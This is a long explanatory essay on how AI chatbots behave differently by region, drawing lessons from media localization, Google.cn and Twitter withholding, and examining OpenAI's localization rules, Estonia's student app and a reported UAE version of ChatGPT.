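# Region-specific AI model behavior and what media localization teaches about it

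## What it means for a model to behave differently by region

Localization means changing a product for a particular market. Film studios, game publishers and software companies have done it for decades, with changes ranging from the language of a menu to the topics a product covers. Region-specific behavior means that the large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI) or Gemini (from Google) responds differently to the same request depending on the region. Sometimes the developer intends the difference, but often it is an unplanned result of how the model learned.

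Most localization is routine, such as dubbing a film into Italian or showing the temperature in Celsius in Toronto and Fahrenheit in Chicago. A company may also change a default, the answer people get when they haven't asked for anything in particular. When Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, asked Gemini which store has the cheapest groceries, it recommended No Frills, Walmart and Food Basics over a Canadian connection and Aldi, Lidl and Tesco over a British one. Omission is more contentious. The cut of *Bohemian Rhapsody* that Chinese cinemas showed in 2019 lacked the scenes about Freddie Mercury's sexuality. Substitution replaces the omitted content with something else, often harmlessly. For Japan, Pixar changed the broccoli that disgusts the girl in *Inside Out* to green peppers, because Japanese children tend to like broccoli. A company can also leave a market,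 as Google did in 2010 when it stopped running a censored search engine in mainland China.

AI developers also use "localization" broadly. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) applies it to local languages and accents, local laws, and cultural norms and values, even though a local law can forbid an answer while a clumsy accent only annoys people.

### Four meanings of "regional"

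Someone who reports that a chatbot "behaves differently in Thailand" could mean that the user is in Thailand, writes in Thai, or asks about Thailand, or that a Thai company made the model. These conditions often occur separately. For example, a Thai student in Sydney may ask an American model about Bangkok in English, and she could infer little about the effect of one condition from evidence about another.

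Take the user's location. Chen and Koudas put 300 English questions, none of which names a place, to ChatGPT and Gemini, and sent every request twice so that they could subtract the ordinary variation between identical requests. They varied location in two ways: through the city that an application declares to the model along with the question, and through the country of the network connection. ChatGPT's sources changed with the declared city and did not respond to the network at all. Gemini ignored the declared location and followed the network, though only as far as the country, so that New York and Los Angeles got the same treatment. An auditor who tested ChatGPT over foreign connections and stopped there would have found no regional behavior. (These tests went through the programming interfaces, mostly to small models, and the consumer apps may differ.)

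The language of a prompt has a separate effect on which country's rules a model describes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", once in English and once in Chinese, without naming a country. When instructed to give a single answer, the models described US rules for 74.5% of the English prompts and China's rules for 53.3% of the Chinese prompts. The developer's home country made little difference. Across all the conditions, the four American models applied US rules in under 1% of their Chinese answers, and the three Chinese models applied Chinese rules in about 3% of their English answers. So a Chinese speaker in California who asks about unemployment benefits in Chinese has a good chance of getting an answer about China's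 rules.

The developer's country sometimes matters. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested models from Korea, China, Japan and the United States on plain facts and then on territorial and historical disputes, including the islands that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima. On the facts, answers mostly followed the language of the question. On the disputes, answers also reflected the model's origin, especially where its home country was a party. Most of the models were small and all are now old, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over, but the design is useful because it can show that a model's answers reflect its origin on some subjects and not others.

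Studies that vary everything at once can still mix up the four. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent sensitive statements to 15 models from 12 countries in 13 languages and counted how often the models refused or gave evasive replies. Russia had the highest rate of any location, at 33.0% against an average of 29.8%. But OpenAI's and Google's hosted models were not available in Russia, so the Russian figure comes from a different set of models. That set includes Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest rate of any model in the study, and leaves out GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. Some of the difference, perhaps all of it, is due to which companies operate in Russia. A comparison within a single model is more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded over 50% of the statements about German politics when the request came from India, about 35% from Germany and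 about 29% from Brazil.

### Where a difference can enter

Regional differences can enter a model's answers at six stages, from the text the model first learns from to the check on who may connect. The stage largely determines who can see the difference, how hard it is to undo, and whether it can be limited to one country.

The earliest source of regional differences is the training data. Most English pages about income tax concern American tax, so a model trained on many of them tends to answer an English question about tax with American rules. Wang and Suresh offer this as a plausible cause of their results but say they cannot show it, because an outsider cannot separate the effect of the data from that of later training or hidden instructions. Most developers do not publish their training data. Removing the effect at its source requires retraining the model, which is very expensive. A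 user can partly avoid the effect by naming the country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers vary by location, in 12 languages. Models still made errors when the question named the country, and American answers made up a larger share of the remaining errors in more accurate models. The effects of training data also follow a model into every country where it is used.

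Post-training is further training of an already trained model to shape how it responds. A developer can use it to localize a model deliberately, as OpenAI is doing with a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, according to Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. Post-training can also unintentionally change which countries a model's answers favor. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after the post-training that teaches them to follow instructions, and found that it made them more American in languages other than English. Instruction-following models are meant to be helpful, so they list several countries' answers, and the extra country tends to be the United States. For example, a question in Korean about "my" international dialing code returned the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. Outsiders can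 make this comparison only when the developer releases both versions as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone who has the weights can also reverse the change with more training, while users of a hosted service can at most try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. The developer has to keep a separate version for a country to confine the change to it, because a change to the shared model affects all users.

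The system prompt is much easier to tailor to a country. It contains instructions that the provider places before the user's message, and software can instantly insert a different version for each country. The user usually cannot see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, says that even developers who build on those models may not know that OpenAI's own system messages exist, and it ranks those messages above anything a developer or user writes. The provider can delete such an instruction as quickly as it added it, but the user has no authority to do so. An instruction can have a regional effect without mentioning a country. In Wang and Suresh's test, telling American models to give only one answer raised the share of their responses that committed to a single country's rules from 37.1% to 75.6%. A product manager who only wanted brisker replies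 could cause the same effect unintentionally.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so their answers can differ by region because the retrieved sources differ. Chen and Koudas found that this happens in ChatGPT in two ways. The model adds the user's city to its search queries, and the search system localizes results even when the query names no place. This is the most visible of the six points because the user can read the citations, although they don't show which sources a search in another city would have returned. It is also easy to reverse, since anyone can ask about another place by name, and an auditor can change the declared city or the network connection. Results can also differ between cities in the same country. Of the businesses that ChatGPT recommended for "near me" questions, 96% appeared in only one of the 15 American cities tested.

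An output filter is a separate program that checks a response before the user gets it; many filters check the request too. *Typhoon 2* (2024), which presents a family of Thai language models, describes a small classifier for topics that are more sensitive in Thailand than elsewhere. The monarchy is the largest of its Thai categories, with 1,380 training examples in English and 352 in Thai; others include student protests and censorship. Another model scored each training text for harm from 1 to 10, and only those above 5 counted as harmful, so the filter is not designed to block every mention of a topic. Because the filter is separate from the model, whoever runs the system can switch it off, or turn it on only for one country's traffic. Users of a hosted service see at most its effects. One way to look for such hidden filters is to run an open-weight model on one's own machine and compare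 it with the company's service. Lipphardt and colleagues did this with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 and measured evasive replies at 26.8% online and 23.2% locally, though their abstract reports the gap in the opposite direction.

The last way a model can differ by region is through access controls. Geoblocking withholds content or a function from users in a given country, and here the provider withholds the whole model. When Lipphardt and colleagues connected from China, Cuba and Iran, the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI displayed a message that they do not serve the country, so the restriction was visible to the user. A user can often get around geoblocking with a VPN, which routes the connection through another country. Geoblocking also doesn't affect an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded.

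A developer can limit a restriction to one country by using a system prompt, a filter or a block on access. If the developer instead trains the restriction into a shared model, it will also affect users in countries whose governments never asked for it.

### Three requests

The rest of the discussion uses three requests as tests. A different thing goes wrong with each if the model gives everyone the same answer.

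The simplest example is the question "What is the emergency phone number?", which Mor-Lan and colleagues included in their set. When asked in Spanish, one model answered "911", which is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112. A region-specific answer is uncontroversial here, and the model's error was not giving one. The correct answer depends on the user's location, and Spanish is a poor guide to it. The model could request the location, as ChatGPT did for 63% of "near me" questions when it had no location, but someone in an emergency may not want a follow-up question, so listing clearly labeled numbers for several countries is probably better.

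Next, a user asks for the name of the gulf between Mexico and the United States. The answer was uncontroversial until January 2025, when a US executive order renamed it the Gulf of America for federal purposes. Mexico and most other countries continued to call it the Gulf of Mexico. Both sides know that the two names refer to the same body of water. An American company answering a Mexican user in English has three cues about which name to put first: its own country, the user's country, and the language. Somebody will see either choice as taking a side. The company can also give both names to everyone.

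A hard case is a request for a protest flyer criticizing the King of Thailand, made once by a user in Bangkok and once by a user in Sydney. Under Thailand's lèse-majesté law, Section 112 of its Criminal Code, anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, queen, heir or regent faces three to fifteen years in prison for each offense. Anyone can file a complaint, and the code also covers offenses committed abroad, so a Thai citizen who hands out the flyer in Sydney may face charges after returning home.

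The model could write the flyer in both cities. In Bangkok it could instead give a refusal, which openly declines the request, or a deflection, which avoids the request without saying so, for instance by producing mild text about civic participation. The provider could add a notice telling the user that it withheld or changed something, and why. The standards for judging these answers are also local. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,954 Thai prompts for testing whether models are safe, and its types of harm include content that "risks offending or destabilizing reverence for the monarchy". A model that writes a sharp enough flyer fails a safety test by that standard, though in Sydney the same answer would count as help with a political leaflet. The public release omits the monarchy prompts to comply with Thai regulations, so outsiders cannot rerun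 that part of the test.

Companies have begun to write down rules for such cases. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec says that in first-party products, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers to the public itself, localization should never override the binding rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the principles containing this exception were unchanged in the October 2026 edition. People disagree about the exception. Those who would all send the user in Madrid to 112 disagree about the flyer, both over whether the user, the developer or the Thai government may decide that the answer in Bangkok should differ from the answer in Sydney, and over what the developer owes the user in Bangkok when it does.

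## The case for fitting models to local law and culture

The most accommodating position is that Thais should decide how a chatbot behaves in Thailand, through their laws and customs, much as they decide what their schools teach. On this view, a company in San Francisco can supply the technology but has no special standing to decide what is respectful or legal in Bangkok.

Governments usually argue for locally adapted models by pointing to their dependence on foreign companies. Very few countries can build one of the most capable models, so the rest have to rent one from a foreign company and accept the assumptions built into it. OpenAI says governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us" and want more than a translated product. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Ivo Visak, who runs Estonia's program for AI in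 schools, said that if Estonians don't steer AI themselves, the market and private companies will. Some countries also build their own models. Arafa reported in *Talking your language* (2026) that a university and a company in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, developed Jais 3, an Arabic model. China legally requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

Researchers add that leaving a model unadapted is not neutral. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that a model trained mostly on English text can translate a political term correctly and still misunderstand it. Wolof speakers in Senegal use the word *demokaraasi*, which looks like "democracy", but fieldwork from the 1990s found that they associate it more with solidarity and collective security than with choosing between candidates. A model that treats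 the two words as equivalent may misread a Senegalese voter who praises a village for voting as a bloc. Similarly, the Arabic *shura* (consultation) carries a religious and communal authority that "deliberation" lacks. Zaghouani wants the communities concerned to help choose the texts and define the categories. The paper is mainly about software that analyzes political texts, and it relies on examples rather than measurements.

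### How far the defaults lean

Survey comparisons support part of this argument. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which are now old. They asked each model ten questions from international values surveys, on matters such as God, abortion, national pride and trust in other people, and compared its answers with those of people in more than 100 countries and territories. All five models came out closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, a group that includes more than the United States. Telling the three newest models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's real ones in 71 to 81% of cases. One line in a prompt can therefore adapt a model considerably, although it didn't help in the remaining cases.

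*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a reason to distrust such results. It found that a model's apparent cultural preferences shifted with the format of the questions, and that resembling a culture on some issues did not predict resembling it on others. Prompting a model to take a particular culture's perspective also had erratic effects. It is therefore risky to conclude from ten survey questions that a model has Danish or American values.

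The case for adaptation is well supported for facts and institutions, but less so for values. Questions about emergency numbers and dialing codes have right answers, so Mor-Lan and colleagues could count the cases where a model wrongly gave the American one. It is plausible that a model's defaults favor some cultures' values, but nobody can yet say precisely by how much.

### Sesame Street and the Windows 95 map

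Television producers developed a way to fit a show to local culture decades ago. When foreign broadcasters asked for *Sesame Street* in the early 1970s, the New York company behind it, now called Sesame Workshop, dubbed the American episodes for many countries and set up co-productions in others. For each co-production, local educators and child development specialists met to write the educational goals. A local team then created its own characters and set, filmed new scenes, and mixed them with dubbed material from the American library. Researchers tested segments with local children. The Workshop reviewed the work throughout, so neither side had full control.

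South Africa's co-production, *Takalani Sesame*, began in 2000. Roughly one in nine South Africans then had HIV, and many children had lost parents to AIDS or knew someone who was ill. In 2002 the show introduced Kami, a cheerful five-year-old Muppet who is HIV-positive and an orphan. Her scenes taught children that they could safely play with her. Several Republican members of Congress wrote to the public broadcaster PBS to object to adding an HIV-positive character to the American show, and PBS replied that it had no plans to do so. A single worldwide version of *Sesame Street* would have had to either leave Kami out or show her on American television despite those objections.

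Mares and Pan (2013), in *Effects of Sesame Street*, pooled 24 studies of more than 10,000 children in 15 countries and found an average learning gain of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The figure covers exposure to the show in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the local design.

The time zone setting in Windows 95 showed a world map that highlighted the zone the user picked. The map showed part of Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, as outside India. Tom Edwards, then a geopolitical strategist at Microsoft, said in 2004 that the problem was eight pixels, out of about 800,000, in the wrong shade of green. Indian law makes it a crime to publish a map of the country that departs from the official survey. By Edwards's account, India banned the product and Microsoft recalled 200,000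 copies, which cost it millions of dollars. Raymond Chen, a Microsoft programmer, remembered it in 2003 as a threat to ban all of the company's software.

According to Chen, Microsoft made a special version of Windows 95 for India, which got the product back on sale. But Pakistan would have had equal reason to object to India's preferred border, and within months of the release Microsoft also removed the highlighting from the map for everyone, so that the map took no position. A chatbot is less able to avoid taking a position, because users will eventually ask it which country Srinagar is in.

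### Estonia's student app

OpenAI's pilot in Estonia resembles the *Sesame Street* method. The national program, AI Leap, covers all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers in the pilot year. Its student app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, and the University of Tartu helped adapt it. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a student who asks ordinary ChatGPT for an essay on the Greek gods gets one, but the Estonian app first responds with questions about what the essay is for and whether time is short. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the team keeps testing the app against them.

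The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and directs students who show signs of distress to Estonian support services. Visak told GovInsider that students use chatbots as diaries, so safety advice has to give the local number, 112, not 911. Local law also shaped the project. Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) gave September 1, 2025 as the date students would get access, but schools had no legal basis for using AI in formal teaching. Estonia amended the law that December, and students got the app in late January 2026.

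How well the app works is still unclear. By March, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half used the app each week. In May, OpenAI wrote in *The next phase of OpenAI's Education for Countries* (2026) that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students", about the number eligible. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report that OpenAI published in November, gives a satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents, more of whom would advise others against the app than recommend it. OpenAI cautions in the report that activation, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and the report contains no learning results. A randomized trial by the University of Tartu, with Stanford and OpenAI, is meant to provide those results.

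Local design hasn't settled concerns about culture either. Ethicists at the University of Tartu identified 12 risks in an analysis commissioned by AI Leap, and their concerns included the survival of Estonian language and culture (Õpetajate Leht, *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses*, 2026). Still, the known changes concern language, teaching style and safety advice. As far as anyone has reported, Estonia has not asked for different answers about its government.

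### The UAE version of ChatGPT

The UAE may have asked for a model fitted to its law and culture. In February 2026, Albergotti reported in Semafor that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT tuned to the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser.

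Some parts of the story are better sourced than others. OpenAI officials confirmed that the company was designing a fine-tuned version for the UAE's government. The references to political outlook and speech restrictions come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the article says only that the finished version "may" restrict content. The claim that attracted the most attention, that the UAE hopes the chatbot will project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, comes from one unnamed person who worked on the project. Even if that person is right about what the UAE wanted, OpenAI may not have agreed to it. Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law blocks content.

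OpenAI is adapting its existing model for the UAE because training a new one would cost too much. Albergotti describes the method as adding new layers to the model through post-training. A person familiar with the technique at OpenAI said that subtle tweaks can tune a model to a dialect by making better use of samples already in its training data. In post-training, developers generally give a model examples of good responses, or scores for its own responses, and adjust its parameters so that it produces more of the preferred kind. The procedure would be the same whether the examples were greetings in Emirati Arabic or flattering accounts of the ruling family. Users might never notice a political slant, although they would notice the dialect immediately, and outside auditors can't easily test a tool that only government staff can use.

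OpenAI published its localization policy on the day of Semafor's report. The policy names Estonia but not the UAE. It rules out changing the substance or balance of facts, but only in first-party products, which may not include a government's internal tool. OpenAI also had financial reasons to accommodate the UAE. MGX, a G42-backed investment company, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI was again seeking money from the region when it signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2, 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026).

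Those agreements are by far the most visible development since February. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot, already running for food imports, that uses OpenAI's models to help officials check applications against regulations. G42's subsidiary Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government, businesses and schools. The state news agency's account, published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a tuned ChatGPT. In *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026), Essaid reported that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the government's partnership with OpenAI to early 2026. That fits Semafor's timing but doesn't show that the two projects are the same. OpenAI does not appear to have announced the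 tuned version as of early December 2026, so outsiders can't check what political line it takes, if it exists.

### Whose values count as local

The UAE project illustrates the main objection to this position, which is that a government's preferences are not the same as its population's culture. About nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners. The country has no legal political parties, and the authorities have arrested and fined people for online posts. If officials there say that a chatbot should respect local values, an Indian engineer or an Emirati dissident in Dubai cannot safely disagree, so "local values" may simply mean the ruler's preferences.

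One reply is that an elected government has a mandate. Estonia's education ministry answers to a parliament that voters can replace, so its description of what Estonians want from a tutor carries some authority. OpenAI used a similar idea when it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments localized versions of ChatGPT. It promised AI rooted in democratic rather than authoritarian values, as Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported. This reply doesn't apply to the UAE, which is not a democracy. It can also fail within democracies, because a majority can vote to silence a minority. In 2021 Hungary's elected parliament prohibited showing minors content that promotes homosexuality, but gay teenagers in Budapest are part of Hungarian culture too. India's map law also came from an elected parliament, though many Kashmiris would draw the border differently.

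A better reply is to consult people other than the government. This can work even when the head of state is hostile to the message, as it did with Kami, an HIV-positive Muppet. While South African educators were planning the character, President Thabo Mbeki was publicly questioning whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government fought a court case to avoid providing a drug that protects babies from infection at birth. The country's education department was still a partner in the show. A program based only on the president's views about HIV would have been much worse.

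But consultation depends on people being free to answer. A panel of Thai teachers could give excellent advice on how a chatbot should address elders, but their honest answer about how it should handle jokes about the king might be a crime, and their caution would look like consensus. Somebody also has to pick the panel, and in the UAE that would presumably be the government. Consultation is also harder for a general chatbot because it gets questions about everything, including the subjects on which a country's citizens agree least. *Takalani Sesame*'s advisers had a limited set of lessons to agree on, and Estonia's 19 criteria cover only tutoring.

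### Verdicts on the three requests

As Visak asks, the model should give the emergency number for the user's location, such as 112 in Madrid and 911 in Mexico City.

The model should name the gulf according to the user's country, so a Mexican user gets "Gulf of Mexico" first even when writing in English to an American company. The choice is harder for American users. "Gulf of America" comes first if adaptation means deferring to the state, but if it means deferring to the culture, someone would need to find out what Americans call it.

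The flyer example also separates following local law from following local opinion, with more at stake. Under local law, the model would refuse to write the flyer in Bangkok but would write it in Sydney. It is much less clear what the model should do if it follows Thai opinion. Move Forward won the most seats in the 2023 election after campaigning to amend the lèse-majesté law, and the Constitutional Court dissolved the party in 2024 because of that campaign. A refusal in Bangkok would certainly follow Thai law, but Thais disagree about whether it would reflect their values, and they can't safely debate the question in public.

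## The case for obeying local law narrowly and telling the user

A company can avoid deciding what Thais value by looking only at what Thai law requires. On this view, it should stay in Thailand, withhold only what the law requires, only there, and tell users about it. Supporters don't have to think the law is good. They argue that people are better off with most of a service, plus a notice about the missing part, than with no service.

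If a company cuts more than the law requires, or hides the cuts, users lose the benefits that were supposed to justify the compromise. Years before ChatGPT existed, Google and Twitter both tried to cut only what local law required and to tell users about it.

### Google's filtered search engine in China

Before 2006, people in mainland China used a Chinese-language version of Google.com that ran on servers abroad, and Chinese internet providers filtered the traffic. In *Testimony of Google Inc*, Schrage (2006) told the US Congress on the company's behalf that Google.com was unreachable about 10% of the time and that many politically sensitive searches never reached Google's servers. Its pages loaded more than seven times slower than those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's market share rose from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's fell below 30%.

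To fix the speed, Google had to put servers inside China. That required a license, which obliged it to remove links to content that was illegal there. Google accepted the terms and launched Google.cn on January 25, 2006. That day, the researcher Nart Villeneuve found in *Google.cn Filtering* (nart, 2006) that Google had dropped entire websites from the results, including BBC News, Human Rights Watch and all of GeoCities, a free service that hosted personal home pages on many subjects.

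When Google.cn filtered out results, it told the user on the results page that some were missing because of local laws, regulations and policies. It did not say how many were missing, which sites they came from or which law applied. Google's *Human rights caucus briefing* (2006) conceded that this was not "a tremendous advance in transparency". But according to the OpenNet Initiative, a project that tracked internet filtering, Microsoft's and Yahoo's Chinese search engines gave no notice at the time. Google.cn also linked to the unfiltered Google.com, which Google promised to keep open. The company did not host Gmail or its blogging service in China, so that private data stored in them would not fall under Chinese law.

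Google openly defended partial access. In *Google in China*, McLaughlin (2006) wrote that filtering "clearly compromises our mission", but that failing to serve a fifth of the world's population compromised it far more. Schrage made the same argument to two House subcommittees on February 15, 2006. He estimated that the filter would affect fewer than 2% of searches in China, because most people were looking for local news, businesses, weather and games. He said that if Google stayed away, Chinese users would have to rely on search companies that cared less about access to information. InternetNews, a trade site, reported that two of the lawmakers, Tom Lantos and Chris Smith, still thought Google had made a fundamental ethical mistake.

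The 2% figure understates the loss because it is an average over all searches, including those for the weather. The affected searches were about Tibet, human rights and other subjects on which a Chinese user had few other sources. The filter also did not reflect what users wanted. In a survey of internet users in five Chinese cities, which Schrage cited in his own testimony, only 7.6% wanted controls on political content online.

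The link to Google.com was also less useful than it looked, especially for censored subjects. It led to the same slow service that Google had just described as unreliable, and Chinese internet providers still filtered it. A user who repeated a sensitive search there would often have seen it fail.

Google struggled most to keep the cuts narrow. Schrage explained that in other countries it removed a result from the national version after receiving a court order or legal notice. In China it had to work out for itself what to remove. Clive Thompson reported in the New York Times Magazine that April that Google's engineers set up a computer inside China, had it try foreign websites one by one, and blacklisted those that the national firewall blocked. This procedure copies the censor's behavior, including its excesses, without establishing what any law requires. In 2008 Villeneuve compared the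 Chinese search services of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Baidu and found that they censored different sites, which suggests that each company was partly guessing.

So Google gave users the notice it had promised, though in a minimal form, but it could not show that it withheld only what the law required. It ended the arrangement in 2010.

### Twitter's country-withheld content

Until 2012, Twitter could comply with a national ban only by deleting a tweet worldwide. On January 26 of that year, it announced that it could now withhold a tweet or account in one country and leave it visible everywhere else. It cited the French and German bans on pro-Nazi content as examples of laws it could accommodate, but said it could not operate in some countries because their ideas about free expression differed too much from its own.

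When Twitter accepted a legal request from a government or another authorized party, it tried to tell the author and then marked the tweet as withheld in that country. In place of the tweet, readers there saw a gray box with the author's username, a statement that Twitter had withheld it in their country, and a link to an explanation. Twitter also sent copies of requests to Chilling Effects, a public archive now called Lumen. Twitter first used the feature in October 2012, when police in Lower Saxony asked it to close the account of a banned neo-Nazi group and it withheld the account only in Germany.

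A German reader could therefore see whose account was blocked and find out who had asked for the block, whereas a Google.cn user learned only that something was missing. The restriction was also easy to get around, because Twitter guessed each user's country from the network connection but let people correct it in their settings. A reader in Berlin could choose another country and see the tweet.

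Twitter attached a machine-readable list of the countries where a tweet was withheld, which let outsiders check its reports. Rima Tanash and colleagues at Rice University collected over 20 million Turkish tweets from late 2014 and early 2015 and found more than 250,000 withheld ones, about a hundred times as many as Twitter had reported. Most were political, and many criticized the Turkish government. Notices in a product are therefore more useful if outsiders can count them.

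The Turkish case also supports an objection to building such a tool at all. When Twitter could only delete tweets worldwide, it had a good reason to refuse a government that wanted to silence its critics. Once it could easily remove a tweet in a single country, refusing became harder to justify. Thailand's information ministry welcomed the new feature within days. Nobody knows how many of the later requests governments would have sent anyway, but a company that adopts this position should expect more requests.

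### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI has published the most specific rules of this kind for a chatbot. Its February 2026 post on localization lets ChatGPT's language or tone vary by country, but not the balance of facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It also promises to identify anything ChatGPT adds because of a legal requirement. Users would learn more from such a notice than they did from Google's, because "this answer omits criticism of the king, which Thai law restricts" at least shows that such criticism exists.

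The post leaves out the Model Spec's exception for legal compliance. The exception appears among the Spec's "red-line principles", which are OpenAI's commitments about how it will deploy its models. It applies to every rule that OpenAI places above the "guideline" level. A rule's level determines what can override it. The context of a conversation can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction from a user, a developer or OpenAI can override a user-level rule. Developers and users cannot override the highest-level rules.

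OpenAI placed objectivity and honesty at the user level, so no localized ChatGPT could slant its answers if the exception didn't exist. The exception lets a law override both rules. Someone who read only the February post would reasonably think that governments couldn't change the balance of facts in ChatGPT's answers, but under the Spec they can.

The Spec's rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so the red-line principle doesn't protect it. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. A model breaks the rule if it replies that the subject is beyond its scope, or if it describes the square's monuments and parades but leaves out the 1989 massacre. Read literally, the red-line principle would let OpenAI localize ChatGPT to give the first reply in a country where no law required it. The second reply would still break the honesty rule, which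 forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as a way of steering users, which models must not do on their own initiative. The gap may therefore be an oversight, but a government's lawyers would notice it.

### Can a required omission leave the balance intact?

A chatbot can sometimes obey a local speech law and still give an accurate, balanced account. German law prohibits denying the Holocaust, and a chatbot can leave out the deniers' claims without unbalancing its account. Under the Spec, models should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and no evidence supports denial. If a court orders the press not to name a crime victim, a chatbot can leave out the name and still describe the crime accurately.

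The situation is different when the law protects one side of a political argument. Suppose a user in Bangkok asks whether the Thai monarchy should have less power, and the model removes whatever might insult the king. The answer keeps the arguments for the monarchy but loses some of the arguments against it, so the balance changes even if every remaining sentence is true. The user learns from a notice that criticism is missing, but not how strong or widely shared it is.

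The developer could restore the balance by declining to give either side's arguments. But praising the king is legal in Thailand, so the developer would then be withholding more than the law requires. On such questions a company can't both obey the law narrowly and stay balanced. The Spec does not settle which should take priority. It says that when a local law changes a response, the model must avoid "undermining users' ability to form informed opinions". An open refusal probably serves that aim better, because a fluent answer with a short notice attached can leave people thinking they have seen most of the arguments.

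Telling users about a restriction can also be technically harder for chatbot providers than it was for Google and Twitter. Those companies removed items that already existed, so their software could record each removal. A chatbot composes each answer from scratch. If the restriction is in an output filter, the provider can program the filter to add a notice whenever it removes something. If the developer trained the restriction into the model, there may be no uncensored draft to compare with the answer, and the developer has to train the model to produce the notice too.

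OpenAI says ChatGPT should notify users when local law has shaped an answer, but its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons: training can lag behind the document, can accidentally teach conflicting behavior, and can't cover every situation. OpenAI released tests with that post to measure compliance, but it does not appear to have reported how often its models give this notice.

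### What the promises mean for a government's version

Outside its own consumer products, OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models and administrators of organizational ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the localization commitments. It says it doesn't require this because the principles "may not make sense in all cases". A separate part of the Spec, on complying with local law, also requires a notice for each omission and isn't limited to consumer products. The table shows how the 2025 rules apply to each kind of product.

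| Rule | ChatGPT for the public | A version for an organization or government |
|---|---|---|
| No use for persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Binding | Binding |
| Localization can't override objectivity or honesty, except to comply with law | Binding | Encouraged |
| A notice in each response that omits something because of local law | Binding | Binding on the customer, though OpenAI can override it |
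| No topic is off limits | A default that localization can override | A default that the customer can override |

OpenAI is reportedly adapting a version of its model for the UAE's government. If civil servants use it through an organization's subscription or a custom application, the government can explicitly instruct it to favor the official view of a dispute. In a close parallel in the Spec, a developer has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action. OpenAI says that the model should comply, and acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. By default, a model should not mislead the user by quietly applying instructions, but this protection doesn't apply if the customer marks the instructions as confidential.

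The notice rule would not help much here, because it covers only omissions that a law requires. If the UAE banned some criticism of its rulers and the tool left it out to comply, the tool would have to tell the user. If a ministry only preferred that the tool avoid the subject, the rule would not apply. A government that doesn't want users told about omissions therefore does better to give an instruction than to pass a law.

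OpenAI's red lines, which bind every deployment, would stop the worst uses. OpenAI says it will not let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or to erode participation in civic life. A tool that consistently flattered the ruling family might count as large-scale manipulation. But the red lines do not define manipulation, and OpenAI, which wants the contract, would interpret the term.

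OpenAI responds that anyone can still use its consumer products, where the full commitments apply. The ordinary ChatGPT would then serve the same purpose as the link to Google.com did in China, and would serve it better because ChatGPT works well in the UAE. But a civil servant will use it to check an answer only if the answer seems off, and a well-made political slant won't make it seem off.

On a plain reading, the limit also affects Estonia's student app, because OpenAI provides ChatGPT Edu to institutions. OpenAI's strictest localization promises may therefore not apply to the pilot it announced alongside them, though nothing suggests that Estonia wants to slant the answers its students get.

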